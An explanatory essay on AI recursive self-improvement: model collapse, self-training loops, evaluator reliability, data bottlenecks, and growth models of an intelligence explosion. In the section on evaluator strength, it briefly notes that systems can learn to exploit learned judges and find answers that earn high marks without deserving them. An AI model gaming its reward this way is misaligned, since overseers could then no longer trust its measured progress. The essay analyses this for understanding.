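Zenil and colleagues offer a simple formula for this. Let P be the true distribution of the data and Q the model's distribution. In round s, a share a_s of the training comes from P and the rest from the current model, so the next model is the average a_s·P + (1 − a_s)·Q. Each round therefore multiplies the gap between Q and P by 1 − a_s. After t rounds,

remaining error = initial error × (1 − a_0)(1 − a_1) … (1 − a_(t−1)).

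If 10% of the training data in each round comes from outside the model, the error after 20 rounds is 0.9^20, or about 12%, of its original size. It keeps shrinking towards zero even though the other 90% of the data is synthetic.

Now let the share fall as 1/(s + 2), so that it is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, then 1/4. The product is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × t/(t + 1) = 1/(t + 1),

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. About 5% of the error is left after 20 rounds and 1% after 99. The outside share goes to zero, and so does the error.

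If the share instead falls as 1/(s + 2)², its first values are 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16. The fraction of the error remaining after t rounds is then 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 and so on, which equals (t + 2)/(2t + 2). After 20 rounds, 52% of the error remains, and the process never removes more than half, however long it runs.

These cases differ in the sum of their shares. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, whereas 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … never reaches 0.65. If the sum grows without limit, the corrections eventually remove all of the initial error. Chen and colleagues summarise Zenil as arguing that a loop degenerates if its outside share vanishes, but Zenil and colleagues now consider that formulation too strong.

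The formula assumes that every model learns its training distribution exactly. With finite samples, each round introduces new errors, and the outside data have to outweigh those too. Zenil and colleagues show that, in a simple model, it is enough for the number of outside examples per round to grow without limit as well. In their example, the total sample in round s is (s + 2)² and the outside share is 1/(s + 2), so the number of outside examples is s + 2. Each round therefore uses more outside data than the last, even though the share shrinks toward zero.

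*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) reaches a similar result for repeatedly fitting a bell curve in several dimensions. A share of real data that slowly shrinks toward zero is enough to avoid collapse, but the estimate of the average converges more slowly as the share shrinks. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied. Both could be right, since a long-run guarantee is little help to someone who trains ten generations. Nobody has measured the necessary share for a large language model in commercial use.

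### Why checking can produce a gain

Outside data of this kind can pull a model back towards the original distribution but can't take it beyond it. Zenil and colleagues point out that a successor that learns only to imitate its predecessor can at best match it. To improve the model, the loop needs some way of selecting good output over bad.

Suppose a model answers 40% of a set of questions correctly, and a checker accepts every correct answer but also 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 40 correct ones and 6 wrong ones, so 87% of the new training data is correct. A successor trained on this data learns from more accurate answers than its predecessor typically produced. If the checker instead accepted half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones, the data would still be 40% correct and the round would achieve nothing. If it accepted a larger share of the wrong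 answers than of the correct ones, the successor would get worse.

Such a checker is useful only if checking is easier than answering, which it often is. For example, factoring 8,051 takes work, but anyone can check the result by multiplying 83 by 97. The same is true of a completed sudoku and of a computer program that comes with good tests. The answer was already implicit in the problem, so this kind of gain doesn't conflict with the data-processing inequality.

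On other tasks, a model is no better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. If it doesn't know the year of an obscure battle, it is unlikely to recognise the right year. *Mind the Gap* (Song and colleagues, 2024) measured the difference between how well language models answer and how well they can pick out their own good answers. It found little or no gap on questions of fact. Where there was a gap, repeated self-training typically closed it within two or three rounds, by which point the model's answers were about as good as its judgement could make them.

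### From answer keys to "zero data"

Researchers have built loops of this kind with less and less human input. In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman and colleagues still relied on people for the questions and correct answers. The model, GPT-J, wrote out its reasoning and an answer. The researchers kept the reasoning that led to the correct answer, retrained the original model on it and repeated the process. When the model answered incorrectly, they gave it the correct answer and asked for reasoning that would lead to it. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, the trained model scored 72.5%, compared with 60% for the same model trained to give answers directly. On school mathematics, it scored 10.7%, compared with 5.8%.

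STaR can only learn from the questions it has, and it stops improving when further rounds solve no new ones. Its evaluator also checks only the final answer. On a question with five options, a random guess is right one time in five, and when it is, the bad reasoning that came before it goes into the training data.

Most requests to a chatbot have no answer key, so in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had the model grade its own answers. They first trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on a few thousand human-written examples of good answers and of grading. The model then wrote four answers to each new request, scored each out of five, and was trained to prefer its best answer to its worst. In a standard comparison, an automatic judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's 9.9% of the time before this self-training, 15.4% after one round and 20.4%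 after two. The model's grading also improved slightly, agreeing with human rankings 82% of the time, up from 79%.

These figures probably overstate the gain, because the average answer more than doubled in length over the two rounds and automatic judges are known to favour long answers. The model improved only slightly in mathematics. Yuan and colleagues ran no further rounds and did not determine how far the process could go.

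*Absolute Zero*, by Zhao and colleagues (2025), also does without human questions. One model both sets and solves short programming puzzles. In each, it must predict a program's output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits some examples. A code executor runs the programs to confirm that each puzzle is valid and to check the solution. As a setter, the model gets the highest reward for puzzles that it rarely but sometimes solves. A 7-billion-parameter version gained about 10 points on average across tests of coding and mathematics, although it had practised only on code. Larger models gained more, from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 13.2 with 14 billion. The smallest model levelled off during training while the larger two were still improving.

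Huang and colleagues (2025) removed even the code executor. In *R-Zero*, two copies of a model take the roles of Challenger and Solver. The Challenger gets the highest reward for mathematical questions on which the Solver's repeated attempts agree about half the time. The Solver then trains on its own most frequent answer as if it were correct, so when that answer is wrong, training makes the error more frequent. A model with 4 billion parameters gained 6.5 points on mathematics tests over three rounds, most of it in the first. Meanwhile, the questions got harder, and the share of the Solver's training answers that were correct, as judged by GPT-4o, fell each round, from 79% to 63%.

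In all four, the researchers' training method stays the same while the model changes, so the loops are iterative rather than recursive.

"Zero data" here means no human-made *tasks* in this final phase of training. Both projects started from Qwen models, which had already learned from trillions of tokens of text, much of it written by people and a lot of it mathematics and code. Absolute Zero also depends on the code executor, which supplies correct program outputs that the model would often get wrong if it worked them out itself. People also chose the puzzle types, wrote the reward rules and decided which tests to report.

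The results depend heavily on the starting model. Zhao and colleagues compared a general Qwen model with one specialised in code. The code model began 3.6 points behind in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead after the same training. A model therefore seems to gain more from a closed loop when it already has more relevant knowledge, which makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the loop.

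### New ability or more reliable ability?

A model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts has a more than 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (1 − 0.98^256). If training raises its success rate to 60%, it will do much better on any test that allows only one attempt. But arguably it has learned nothing new, and just succeeds more often at something it could already do.

Yue and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, which examined models trained by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, the technique that Absolute Zero and R-Zero adapt. The trained models solved more problems than the original models when each had one attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then overtook them, so training had made the models more reliable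 on some problems but less able to solve others. This resembles the loss of rare cases in model collapse, although here a correct evaluator checked the answers throughout.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model on mathematics with random rewards. Its score on a standard test rose by 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so most of that 21-point gain must have come from habits the model already had, such as working through problems in code. Other families of models gained little or nothing from random rewards. Many self-training experiments use Qwen models, so a gain of a few points on one of them is weak evidence that self-training has taught the model anything.

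There is also evidence that training can add ability, at least when it runs for long enough on tasks where the model has much to learn. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks than was usual. The trained model consistently solved some logic puzzles that the original model failed on every attempt. It improved least on tasks where the original was already strong. AlphaZero is a much clearer example of training adding ability, though it had exact rules and a search procedure to learn from.

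The distinction matters less for the speed of self-improvement than it seems. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task in only 12% of attempts, but at 99% per step it completes 82%. So a model that only becomes more reliable at short tasks can complete long ones that were practically out of its reach, and may then learn from them. These gains are limited, though, because reliability can't exceed 100%, and a loop that only concentrates on known solutions will eventually need new ones.

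### The strength of the evaluator

Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by how trustworthy they are. Proof checkers and other formal verifiers come first because they never accept an invalid proof. Running code against tests comes second, since tests are reliable but can miss faults. Next are learned judges, such as a model trained to predict which answers people prefer, which can be wrong and which a system can learn to exploit. A model's own confidence, or the agreement between its answers, comes last. In the papers they surveyed, researchers tended to demonstrate stronger improvement with more trustworthy evaluators. Chen and colleagues describe this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law.

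The four methods above fit this ranking fairly well. Absolute Zero's evaluator is on the second level, the self-rewarding model's is on the third, and R-Zero's is on the lowest, where label quality declined most visibly. The comparison is imperfect because the methods used different models and tests, and because strong evaluators exist mostly in mathematics and programming, where models have also had plenty of good training data. The higher-ranked evaluators also apply to fewer tasks. A proof checker can't assess a business plan, whereas a model can report its confidence about anything.

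In a more direct test by Chen and colleagues, models from three providers criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds without outside feedback. The amount of change per round fell by 55%, and the revisions mostly reworded the existing answers. Adding a single outside verification step in the third round was enough to get the models making progress again, at least over this short run.

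A reliable evaluator still doesn't guarantee steady progress. In another study, a model learned to write code with tests as its reward, and its success rate rose and then collapsed during the same run, sometimes to nearly zero, although the tests were sound. Loops that set their own tasks can also settle on a narrow range of problems that earn good rewards but no longer provide anything new to learn from. Filtering output by preference has a related drawback. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) reviews work that uses people's choices or a reward model's scores to select which output goes back into training. This can prevent collapse, but in effect each round also optimises the model for whatever those people prefer or the reward model scores highly.

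Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind generalized these requirements in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024). He considers an agent in a closed system, which an outside observer can measure but not influence. He argues that the agent can master any ability the observer cares about if it meets three conditions. Its feedback must be informative and agree with what the observer wants, its experience must cover a broad enough range of situations, and it must have enough capacity and computing power to learn from that experience.

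Model collapse is mainly a failure of coverage, while R-Zero's falling label accuracy is a failure of feedback. Schaul regards coverage and feedback as difficulties of principle, and computing power as a practical constraint that may ease with time. More computing power doesn't automatically fix coverage or feedback, and it can make the effects of poor feedback worse, because a system that searches harder for high marks is more likely to find answers that don't deserve them. Schaul's conditions concern what a closed system can eventually learn and don't specify how long that would take.

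## Is learning from the outside world necessarily slow?

A system that takes in outside information avoids the main problems of a closed loop, but it can't learn from an experiment that hasn't finished. This wait isn't always decisive, though people who expect slow progress in AI often treat it that way. A great deal of outside information is already recorded, and computers can read it very quickly. When information hasn't been recorded yet, the speed of improvement depends on how much of it each improvement needs and how fast it arrives, and some experiments take a fixed time no matter who runs them.

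### Hanson and Yudkowsky on content

Hanson made an influential case for slow progress in a debate with Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published it as an e-book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, in 2013. Yudkowsky expected a "foom", in which one AI project improves itself so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world. Hanson thought Yudkowsky overrated *architecture*, the general design by which a mind learns and reasons, and underrated *content*, what fills that design. Content included facts, such as the capital of France, and also anything that helps a mind direct its attention well.

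Hanson argued that minds, like cells, ecosystems and developed economies, need a lot of good content as well as good structure. He thought content builds up slowly as many people contribute, and groups with common standards can use one another's improvements, so someone who starts from scratch alone rarely beats them. His example was Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand in a form that computers could reason with. Lenat had earlier built EURISKO, a self-improving program of the 1980s, and concluded from it that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little.

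Yudkowsky replied that intelligence means being able to learn many things rather than already knowing them. He thought a well-designed mind would need so little data that it could get enough from a few programmers acting as teachers and, later, from the internet. He also doubted that AI systems could easily trade content, because two systems with different designs would store even a simple concept like "apple" in incompatible ways.

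Hanson expected AI systems to be able to use a database like Cyc well before they could understand ordinary human writing. Language models instead learned from ordinary writing and don't need Cyc. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later assessment of the debate, sides with Yudkowsky on Cyc and notes that Hanson had conceded at least part of the point by 2011.

But Cyc's failure doesn't settle the larger dispute. Developers train language models on trillions of words, far more than a small group of teachers could write, and the code that defines a model's architecture is short by comparison. So Hanson was largely right about how much content AI would need, but wrong about how AI would acquire it, because a single company can now train a model on much of humanity's written record in a few months.

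### Learning through trade

Hall's advice that an AI should earn money and buy improvements from specialists fits Hanson's view that ability is spread through an economy. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI could spend a year designing a chip that is 10% faster than its current one, or spend that year doing paid work and buy a chip that is 40% faster. The AI gains more by working and buying the chip, even if it is a competent designer, because the chipmaker has far more designers and experience.

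According to Yampolskiy, Hall's analysis of the returns on such investment gave growth at twice the rate of Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Doubling every year would give about a 1,000-fold gain in a decade, compared with 32-fold under Moore's law. That would transform an economy, but over years rather than days. The argument assumes that the specialists stay better at their jobs than the AI. Once the AI overtook them, it would have less reason to buy from them.

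AI companies already buy much of the data their models learn from. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples, and the startup Mechanize turns real-world software into practice tasks for AI. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives both examples. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, puts the companies' spending on outside data at billions of dollars a year.

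A company can learn faster by buying outside expertise, but only as fast as its suppliers can work. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training environments for AI developers. He told Transformer that teaching models to resist malicious instructions takes experts in attacking AI systems, and that the supply of top experts is limited. He warned that anyone who tries to go too quickly will "just produce slop".

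### Benthall's argument about data

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, turned the dependence on data into an explicit argument against an intelligence explosion. He starts from a formula that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

*Optimisation power* is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, and *recalcitrance* is the system's resistance to being improved. When the system works on itself, optimisation power grows with its intelligence, so intelligence can grow exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant. Benthall points out that recalcitrance might grow too, for example because the easiest discoveries come first. If doubling the system's intelligence doubles both optimisation power and recalcitrance, intelligence grows linearly.

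To test whether recalcitrance rises, Benthall considers prediction, which almost every intelligent task involves. His ideal predictor starts with a *prior*, meaning a probability for each hypothesis before it sees any data, and updates these probabilities as data arrive. It can calculate the updates more accurately until they are perfect, and faster up to the limit of its hardware. It can't intelligently choose a better prior, because its only grounds for changing its beliefs are data. Its remaining option is to get better data, which requires interacting with whatever it is trying to predict.

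The limits on accuracy and speed leave a lot of room for improvement, because no computer can do the ideal calculation for most realistic problems. Benthall's point about priors holds only for his idealised reasoner. An engineer can test ten learning algorithms on old data and keep the one that learns fastest. This improves the practical equivalent of a prior without any new observations.

Benthall lists the recalcitrance of data as "unknown" because it depends on the system's environment. His argument therefore shows that a system needs the outside world to gather data, but not that gathering data is slow. He doesn't claim to have ruled out an intelligence explosion, and concludes that concern about AI would be better directed at policy on who can access and store data.

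### Recorded information and new information

A library is a *stock* of information. It may have taken centuries to collect, but a machine can read it as fast as its hardware allows. Experimental results, user reactions and robots' experiences arrive as a *flow*, at a rate that depends partly on the world. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that a machine that learned to read with real understanding could quickly absorb much of what people had written. Its abilities might then jump, because the stock had built up before the machine could use it.

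General relativity required both thinking about existing data and waiting for new data. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly more than Newton's theory allowed. Albert Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915. The crucial data had been in print for over 50 years, so a faster thinker could in principle have explained it much sooner. But Einstein's theory also predicted how far the sun's gravity would bend starlight. Astronomers tested this during the solar eclipse of 1919, and a faster thinker would still have had to wait for an eclipse.

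Yudkowsky made the much bolder claim in *That Alien Message* (2008) that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. Even if this is true, the superintelligence could not confirm the hypothesis from the video. For an apple near the Earth's surface, the predictions of Newton's and Einstein's theories differ by roughly one part in a billion, which no webcam could detect.

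Stocks of existing data can be valuable in experimental sciences too. DeepMind trained AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over several decades. The program could learn from all of them within weeks, but only because biologists had already done the slow experiments and published the results in a shared database.

A lot of useful knowledge has never been written down. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told Transformer that AI research depends on many such skills, including judging which experiments are promising, running huge computer clusters and manufacturing chips. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, he said, developers would need months of recordings just to begin. The first attempt to train on them would fail, and learning to use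 this new kind of data would take more time. He thinks such delays could add several years to an AI takeoff.

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) expect powerful AI to make such local, unwritten knowledge easier to record and transfer. Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, an AI could collect 300 years of experience in each job in four months. The AI could then pool what it learned and share it among all its copies, which people can't do.

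Those 300 years would include thousands of examples of common tasks but, unlike a single 300-year career, no complete project longer than four months. An AI could learn from them how to prepare a company's accounts, but little about which business strategies work over a decade. Companies might also refuse to share their recordings, because an AI trained on them could help their competitors. Forethought suggests training a separate AI for each company, which would protect its secrets but make learning slower than pooling their data would.

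### How waiting limits speed

Two illustrations with invented figures show how much a wait can matter. In the first, a research cycle takes 100 days, of which 80 go on thinking and 20 on waiting for the world. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, the 80 days shrink to 0.8. The cycle then takes 20.8 days, so the research goes only 4.8 times faster. Even infinitely fast thinking would make it only five times faster. If waiting takes up a share w of the original cycle and everything else becomes s times faster, then

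speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. It treats the waiting time as fixed, but a better researcher may be able to shorten it by running several experiments at once or skipping those with predictable results. In this example, a 50-fold speed-up would require cutting the wait from 20 days to 1.2 days.

In the second illustration, outside data arrive at 10 units a month. The first improvement needs 100 units, and each later one needs half as much as the one before. The first therefore takes ten months, the second five, and the third two and a half. The total data needed never exceeds 200 units, so the whole series ends within 20 months, however many improvements it contains. But if every improvement needs at least 20 units, each takes at least two months, and from the fourth onwards the rate stays at six improvements a year.

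The need might also keep falling, but more slowly. If the n-th improvement needs 100/n units, the first five need 100, 50, 33, 25 and 20. Ten improvements take about 29 months, 100 take 52 and 1,000 take 75. Each further 23 months multiplies the number of improvements by about ten, which is exponential growth. The time per round approaches zero here too, but not fast enough to fit infinitely many rounds into a finite time. Forethought's mathematical analysis of intelligence explosions similarly finds that growth can't head towards infinity at a finite date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero.

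A growing flow can have the same effect as a falling need. If every improvement needed 100 units but the flow doubled each round, the rounds would again take 10, 5 and 2.5 months. This might happen for a while to a company that attracts many more users with each version of its product.

Forethought uses similar reasoning to argue that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion without preventing it. If a shortage makes every step take 50% longer, each step can still be shorter than the last. In the halving example, the series would then end within 30 months instead of 20. This reasoning holds for a delay proportional to the length of the step, but not for a minimum waiting time. A two-month wait hardly matters in a ten-year project, but it makes a one-day project take about two months.

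### How fast is the need for data falling?

*Data efficiency*, or sample efficiency, is how much a system learns from a given amount of data. People are still far more data-efficient than machines. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, whereas the driverless-car company Waymo needed many orders of magnitude more, according to Transformer. By early adolescence, a person has heard or read perhaps 100 million words, compared with trillions for a large language model. These comparisons somewhat overstate people's advantage, because the teenager has already spent years learning how objects and other people move, and the language model learns about many more subjects. But they still suggest that machines could learn from much less data than they need today.

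Researchers have rapidly reduced the amount of experience a program needs to learn video games. In 2015 DeepMind's DQN program learned to play Atari games from 200 million frames of each game. In 2021 another program, EfficientZero, performed about as well after 400,000 frames, or roughly two hours of play. This 500-fold reduction in about six years amounts to halving the data needed every eight months. EfficientZero achieved it partly by learning a model of each game and using it to plan, which takes much more computing per frame. Atari games are also far simpler than most real-world tasks, and a program can restart them at any time.

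Forethought considers it unclear how much the data efficiency of language model training has improved, and notes that much of the apparent progress in training methods may have come from better data. Models already need far fewer examples to learn from the prompt than from training data, though learning from the prompt still has serious weaknesses. Forethought expects this kind of learning to improve a great deal once AI is doing most AI research.

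Forethought also describes two ways in which the need for data could rise as AI advances. First, today's models learned current machine-learning techniques from millions of human-written articles, tutorials and programs. A technique newly invented by an AI would have no such literature, so the AI might use it less well than older ones. The AI could write the literature itself, but that would take time and computing power. Second, developers can now improve their data by paying human experts for demonstrations, but once AI surpasses those experts, it will have to produce anything better itself. Forethought has not measured the effect of these problems, but would be surprised if they more than doubled the length of an intelligence explosion in AI software.

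### Would digital learning carry over to the physical world?

Forethought's optimism depends heavily on the difference between a trained network and the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both games. Evolution shaped the human brain for hunting and gathering, and people have since used it to learn physics and medicine. If an AI working only on digital tasks found a learning algorithm as efficient as human learning, it might therefore be able to learn physical jobs from a modest amount of real-world data. Forethought suggests testing candidate algorithms on digital tasks very different from the ones used to develop them, and on a few real-world tasks.

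Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, is much more doubtful. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed argues that an isolated AI improving itself against benchmarks would only seem to approach superintelligence, because its gains would not carry over outside the laboratory. He expects superhuman ability in other fields to depend mostly on using AI in those fields and collecting the resulting data.

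Forethought's tests would help detect this problem, but they wouldn't remove it. A learning algorithm can transfer well between tasks that share important features, such as exact rules and harmless failures that use few resources, and still do badly on tasks without them. AlphaZero, for example, transferred easily from Go to chess, but both games have perfect simulators. The human brain is better evidence that an efficient general learner is possible, though it doesn't show how soon anyone will build one.

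The two sides therefore expect very different delays. Forethought predicts that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion. Some of the sceptics Transformer describes expect such changes to take perhaps five years, while others expect 20 or more.

### Fields with fast and slow feedback

Feedback can be very fast in mathematics, where a computer can check a formal proof in seconds or minutes. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that AI should learn mainly from its own experience, because that data, unlike a fixed collection of human examples, improves as the agent does. They describe how DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. AlphaProof also needed outside information,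 in the form of about a million human-written problem statements that DeepMind automatically translated into formal language. But the problems already existed, and checking the proofs took only computation. An agent that learns from patients or factories can't generate experience nearly as fast.

Feedback comes almost as fast in software as in mathematics when good tests exist, since running them may take only minutes. AI research benefits from this, and an AI company can also study its own researchers' work without asking outsiders for access. Tests can show that a program works today, but its programmers may need a year or more to find out whether they can still maintain it.

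In robotics, each attempt takes time to carry out physically. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that keeps missing its grip on an object. After each attempt, a person or another system may have to put the object back. If the robot's sensors mistake a light touch for a firm hold, it learns from a false success. Its gripper also wears down with practice, and if it breaks the object, restoring an older version of the software doesn't repair the damage.

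If one attempt, including the reset, takes 30 seconds, a single robot would need more than four and a half years of non-stop practice to make 4.9 million attempts, the number of games that AlphaGo Zero played in three days. Nearly 570 robots sharing their results could do it in three days, so buying more robots can overcome this kind of delay. But Luo and colleagues report that adding data that robots collect by themselves often brings only modest gains, which level off and sometimes reverse. One possible reason is that a robot keeps practising the grips it is already good at. None of the physical studies they reviewed has isolated an improvement that came from recursion.

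Driverless cars have faced a further delay because their mistakes can kill people. In a case study cited by Transformer, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare these cars with AlphaZero. Both improved through repeated practice, but AlphaZero took hours while the cars have taken decades, because safety and practical constraints limited how quickly each version could learn on the road. Simulators can speed up some of this work, but developers need real driving data to find out where the simulators are wrong.

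Biology has some of the longest unavoidable waits. Bacteria can divide in less than an hour, so some experiments on them finish in a day. A mouse lives for two or three years, and a full test of whether a drug lengthens its life takes about that long. With 100,000 mice instead of 100, a laboratory could test more drugs at once, but each test would take just as long. As Transformer notes, an AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing in people. Researchers could shorten the wait by measuring something that changes earlier, such as a chemical in the blood, but they would first need evidence that it predicts how long people live. Stored blood samples and old medical records can sometimes provide that evidence without another long study.

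## When does improving the improver make progress accelerate?

The argument for explosive progress is strongest for AI that works on AI itself, because the experiments run on computers and many finish within hours or days, whereas researchers who study aging in mice must wait for the mice to age. Even in AI research, a better improver speeds up progress only if its ability grows faster than the remaining improvements become harder to find. Economists express this balance as a single number, r. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, and published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold.

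### The argument for an explosion

Yudkowsky made the case in posts on Overcoming Bias in late 2008, during his debate with Hanson. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, he described human progress as a chain that never loops back to its start. Evolution produced the human brain, people used it to invent science, and they used science to develop technology. But nobody has used technology to rebuild the brain, so the improver has hardly changed in thousands of years. An AI would close the loop if it could solve the problem Yudkowsky phrased as "redesign your own cognitive algorithms". Lambert (2026) quotes this phrase in *Lossy self-improvement*, then argues that self-improvement is real but won't lead to a fast takeoff.

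Yudkowsky thought that such a loop would almost certainly either slow to a halt or accelerate sharply. Steady growth would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he considered unlikely. He said it would be very odd if Moore's law kept its present pace once the improving computers were doing the research.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* allows for three outcomes. In a *fizzle*, each improvement leads to less further improvement than the one before, and the process soon stops. In a *combustion*, improvements keep coming at a pace closer to that of ordinary economic growth. In an *explosion*, each improvement makes further ones come faster.

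Yudkowsky drew part of his evidence against a fizzle from human evolution. The human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same layout, yet people have built cities and flown to the Moon. Natural selection produced the necessary changes within a few million years, without foresight, and Yudkowsky saw no sign that later changes had been much harder to produce than earlier ones. The comparison probably overstates the role of brains, because engineers also draw on knowledge accumulated over thousands of generations, which Hanson emphasised.

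In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) recast Good's argument as an induction, in which a first step is possible and each step makes the next one possible. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. If design ability rises at least in proportion to intelligence, as Chalmers assumes, that machine can design one at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. Unless a disaster or a deliberate decision interrupted the series, the fiftieth machine would be more than 100 times as intelligent as the people who built the first.

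Chalmers considered the objection that returns might diminish, which Walsh later illustrated with a series in which each gain is half the previous one. Chalmers doubted that returns would diminish, because small differences in ability between people seem to make large differences to what they design. His example was Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, while most people invent nothing comparable. But one great invention doesn't show that returns would hold up over a long series in which the easiest inventions come first. Chalmers's induction also does not establish how long each machine would take to design.

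### The growth equation

Most recent models of the loop start from a theory of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. For AI software, its central equation is

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β).

Here A is software efficiency, or how much AI work a given computer can do, R is research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 41% faster, because they duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating, which economists call "stepping on toes". The exponent β (beta) describes "fishing out", which means ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If β is 1, doubling efficiency halves the percentage gain the same team makes each month.

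In Jones's theory, technology grows at a steady rate because growth in the number of researchers offsets the increasing difficulty of the work. Moore's law could therefore hold for decades without the fine balance that Yudkowsky found so unlikely. A closed loop on fixed hardware gets no new researchers from outside, so it has to produce its own.

Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed set of computers. If its software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers do twice as much research. R therefore rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

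growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β).

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, or in other words if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

When λ is 1, r is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. At r = 1.4, doubling the total multiplies efficiency by 2^1.4, or about 2.6, and the AI workforce grows by the same factor. The next doubling of the total takes twice as much work, but the workforce is 2.6 times as large, so that doubling takes less time. At r = 0.7, the workforce becomes only 1.6 times as large, so the next doubling takes longer.

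The following figures assume that λ is 1 and that efficiency takes six months to double the first time.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to 32-fold efficiency | Time to 1,024-fold efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 59 months | 27 years |
| 1 | The same | 30 months | 5 years |
| 1.4 | 0.82 times as long | 21 months | 29 months |

All three loops are recursive, since each gain makes the AI better at research. Progress in a recursive loop can therefore slow, stay steady or accelerate.

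The length of the first doubling matters too. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that soon after AI can fully automate AI research, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress would become much faster whether or not it then kept accelerating. If that cut the first doubling from six months to one month, even the loop with r = 0.7 would reach 32-fold efficiency in about ten months, sooner than the accelerating loop in the table, although each doubling would take longer than the last.

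### Do many AI researchers add up?

Suppose β is 0.71. If λ is 1, r is 1.4 and growth accelerates. If λ is 0.5, r is 0.7 and growth slows, even though ideas are no harder to find. The outcome can therefore depend on how well large numbers of AI systems work together, which data on human research teams may not show.

Yudkowsky himself gave an example of how badly minds can combine. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against more than 50,000 people, who discussed each move online and voted on it. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam reviews experiments on AI systems and reports that running more agents in parallel helps finish many problems sooner, but the gains on harder problems diminish very quickly and may stop altogether. He concludes that models predicting an intelligence explosion assume much larger gains from parallel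 work than experiments have found, though he acknowledges that the data are thin and could change.

This evidence is less damaging if an AI company can use its efficiency gains to run its models faster. A company whose software becomes twice as efficient can run twice as many copies, or may be able to run the same number faster. A researcher who thinks twice as fast doesn't duplicate anyone else's work and can build on each result sooner. Some steps in running a model have to happen in sequence, though, so a company can't always turn spare computing power into speed.

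### Why no real process reaches the end date

With r = 1.4, each doubling takes 0.82 times as long as the last, so an infinite series of doublings takes only about 33 months. Taken literally, the equation implies that efficiency becomes infinite at that point. The philosopher Toby Ord writes in Forethought's mathematical analysis of August 2026 that he isn't sure anyone in the field believes this would happen. Researchers expect the equation to stop describing reality before then.

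In this example the tenth doubling takes a month, the twentieth about four days and the thirtieth 14 hours. By then the software would be a billion times as efficient as at the start. Many algorithms don't have that much room for improvement. Merge sort, a sorting method from the 1940s, can put a list of 1,000 items in order with at most about 5% more comparisons than the theoretical minimum. Nobody knows how close today's AI software is to its limits.

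Human population followed such a curve for most of its history, then stopped following it. The economist Michael Kremer found that for most of the last million years, the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. In his model, more people produce more inventions, which support more people. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to about 2,000 years of estimates and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Instead, the growth rate peaked in the 1960s and then fell as people had fewer children. The world now has a little over eight billion people.

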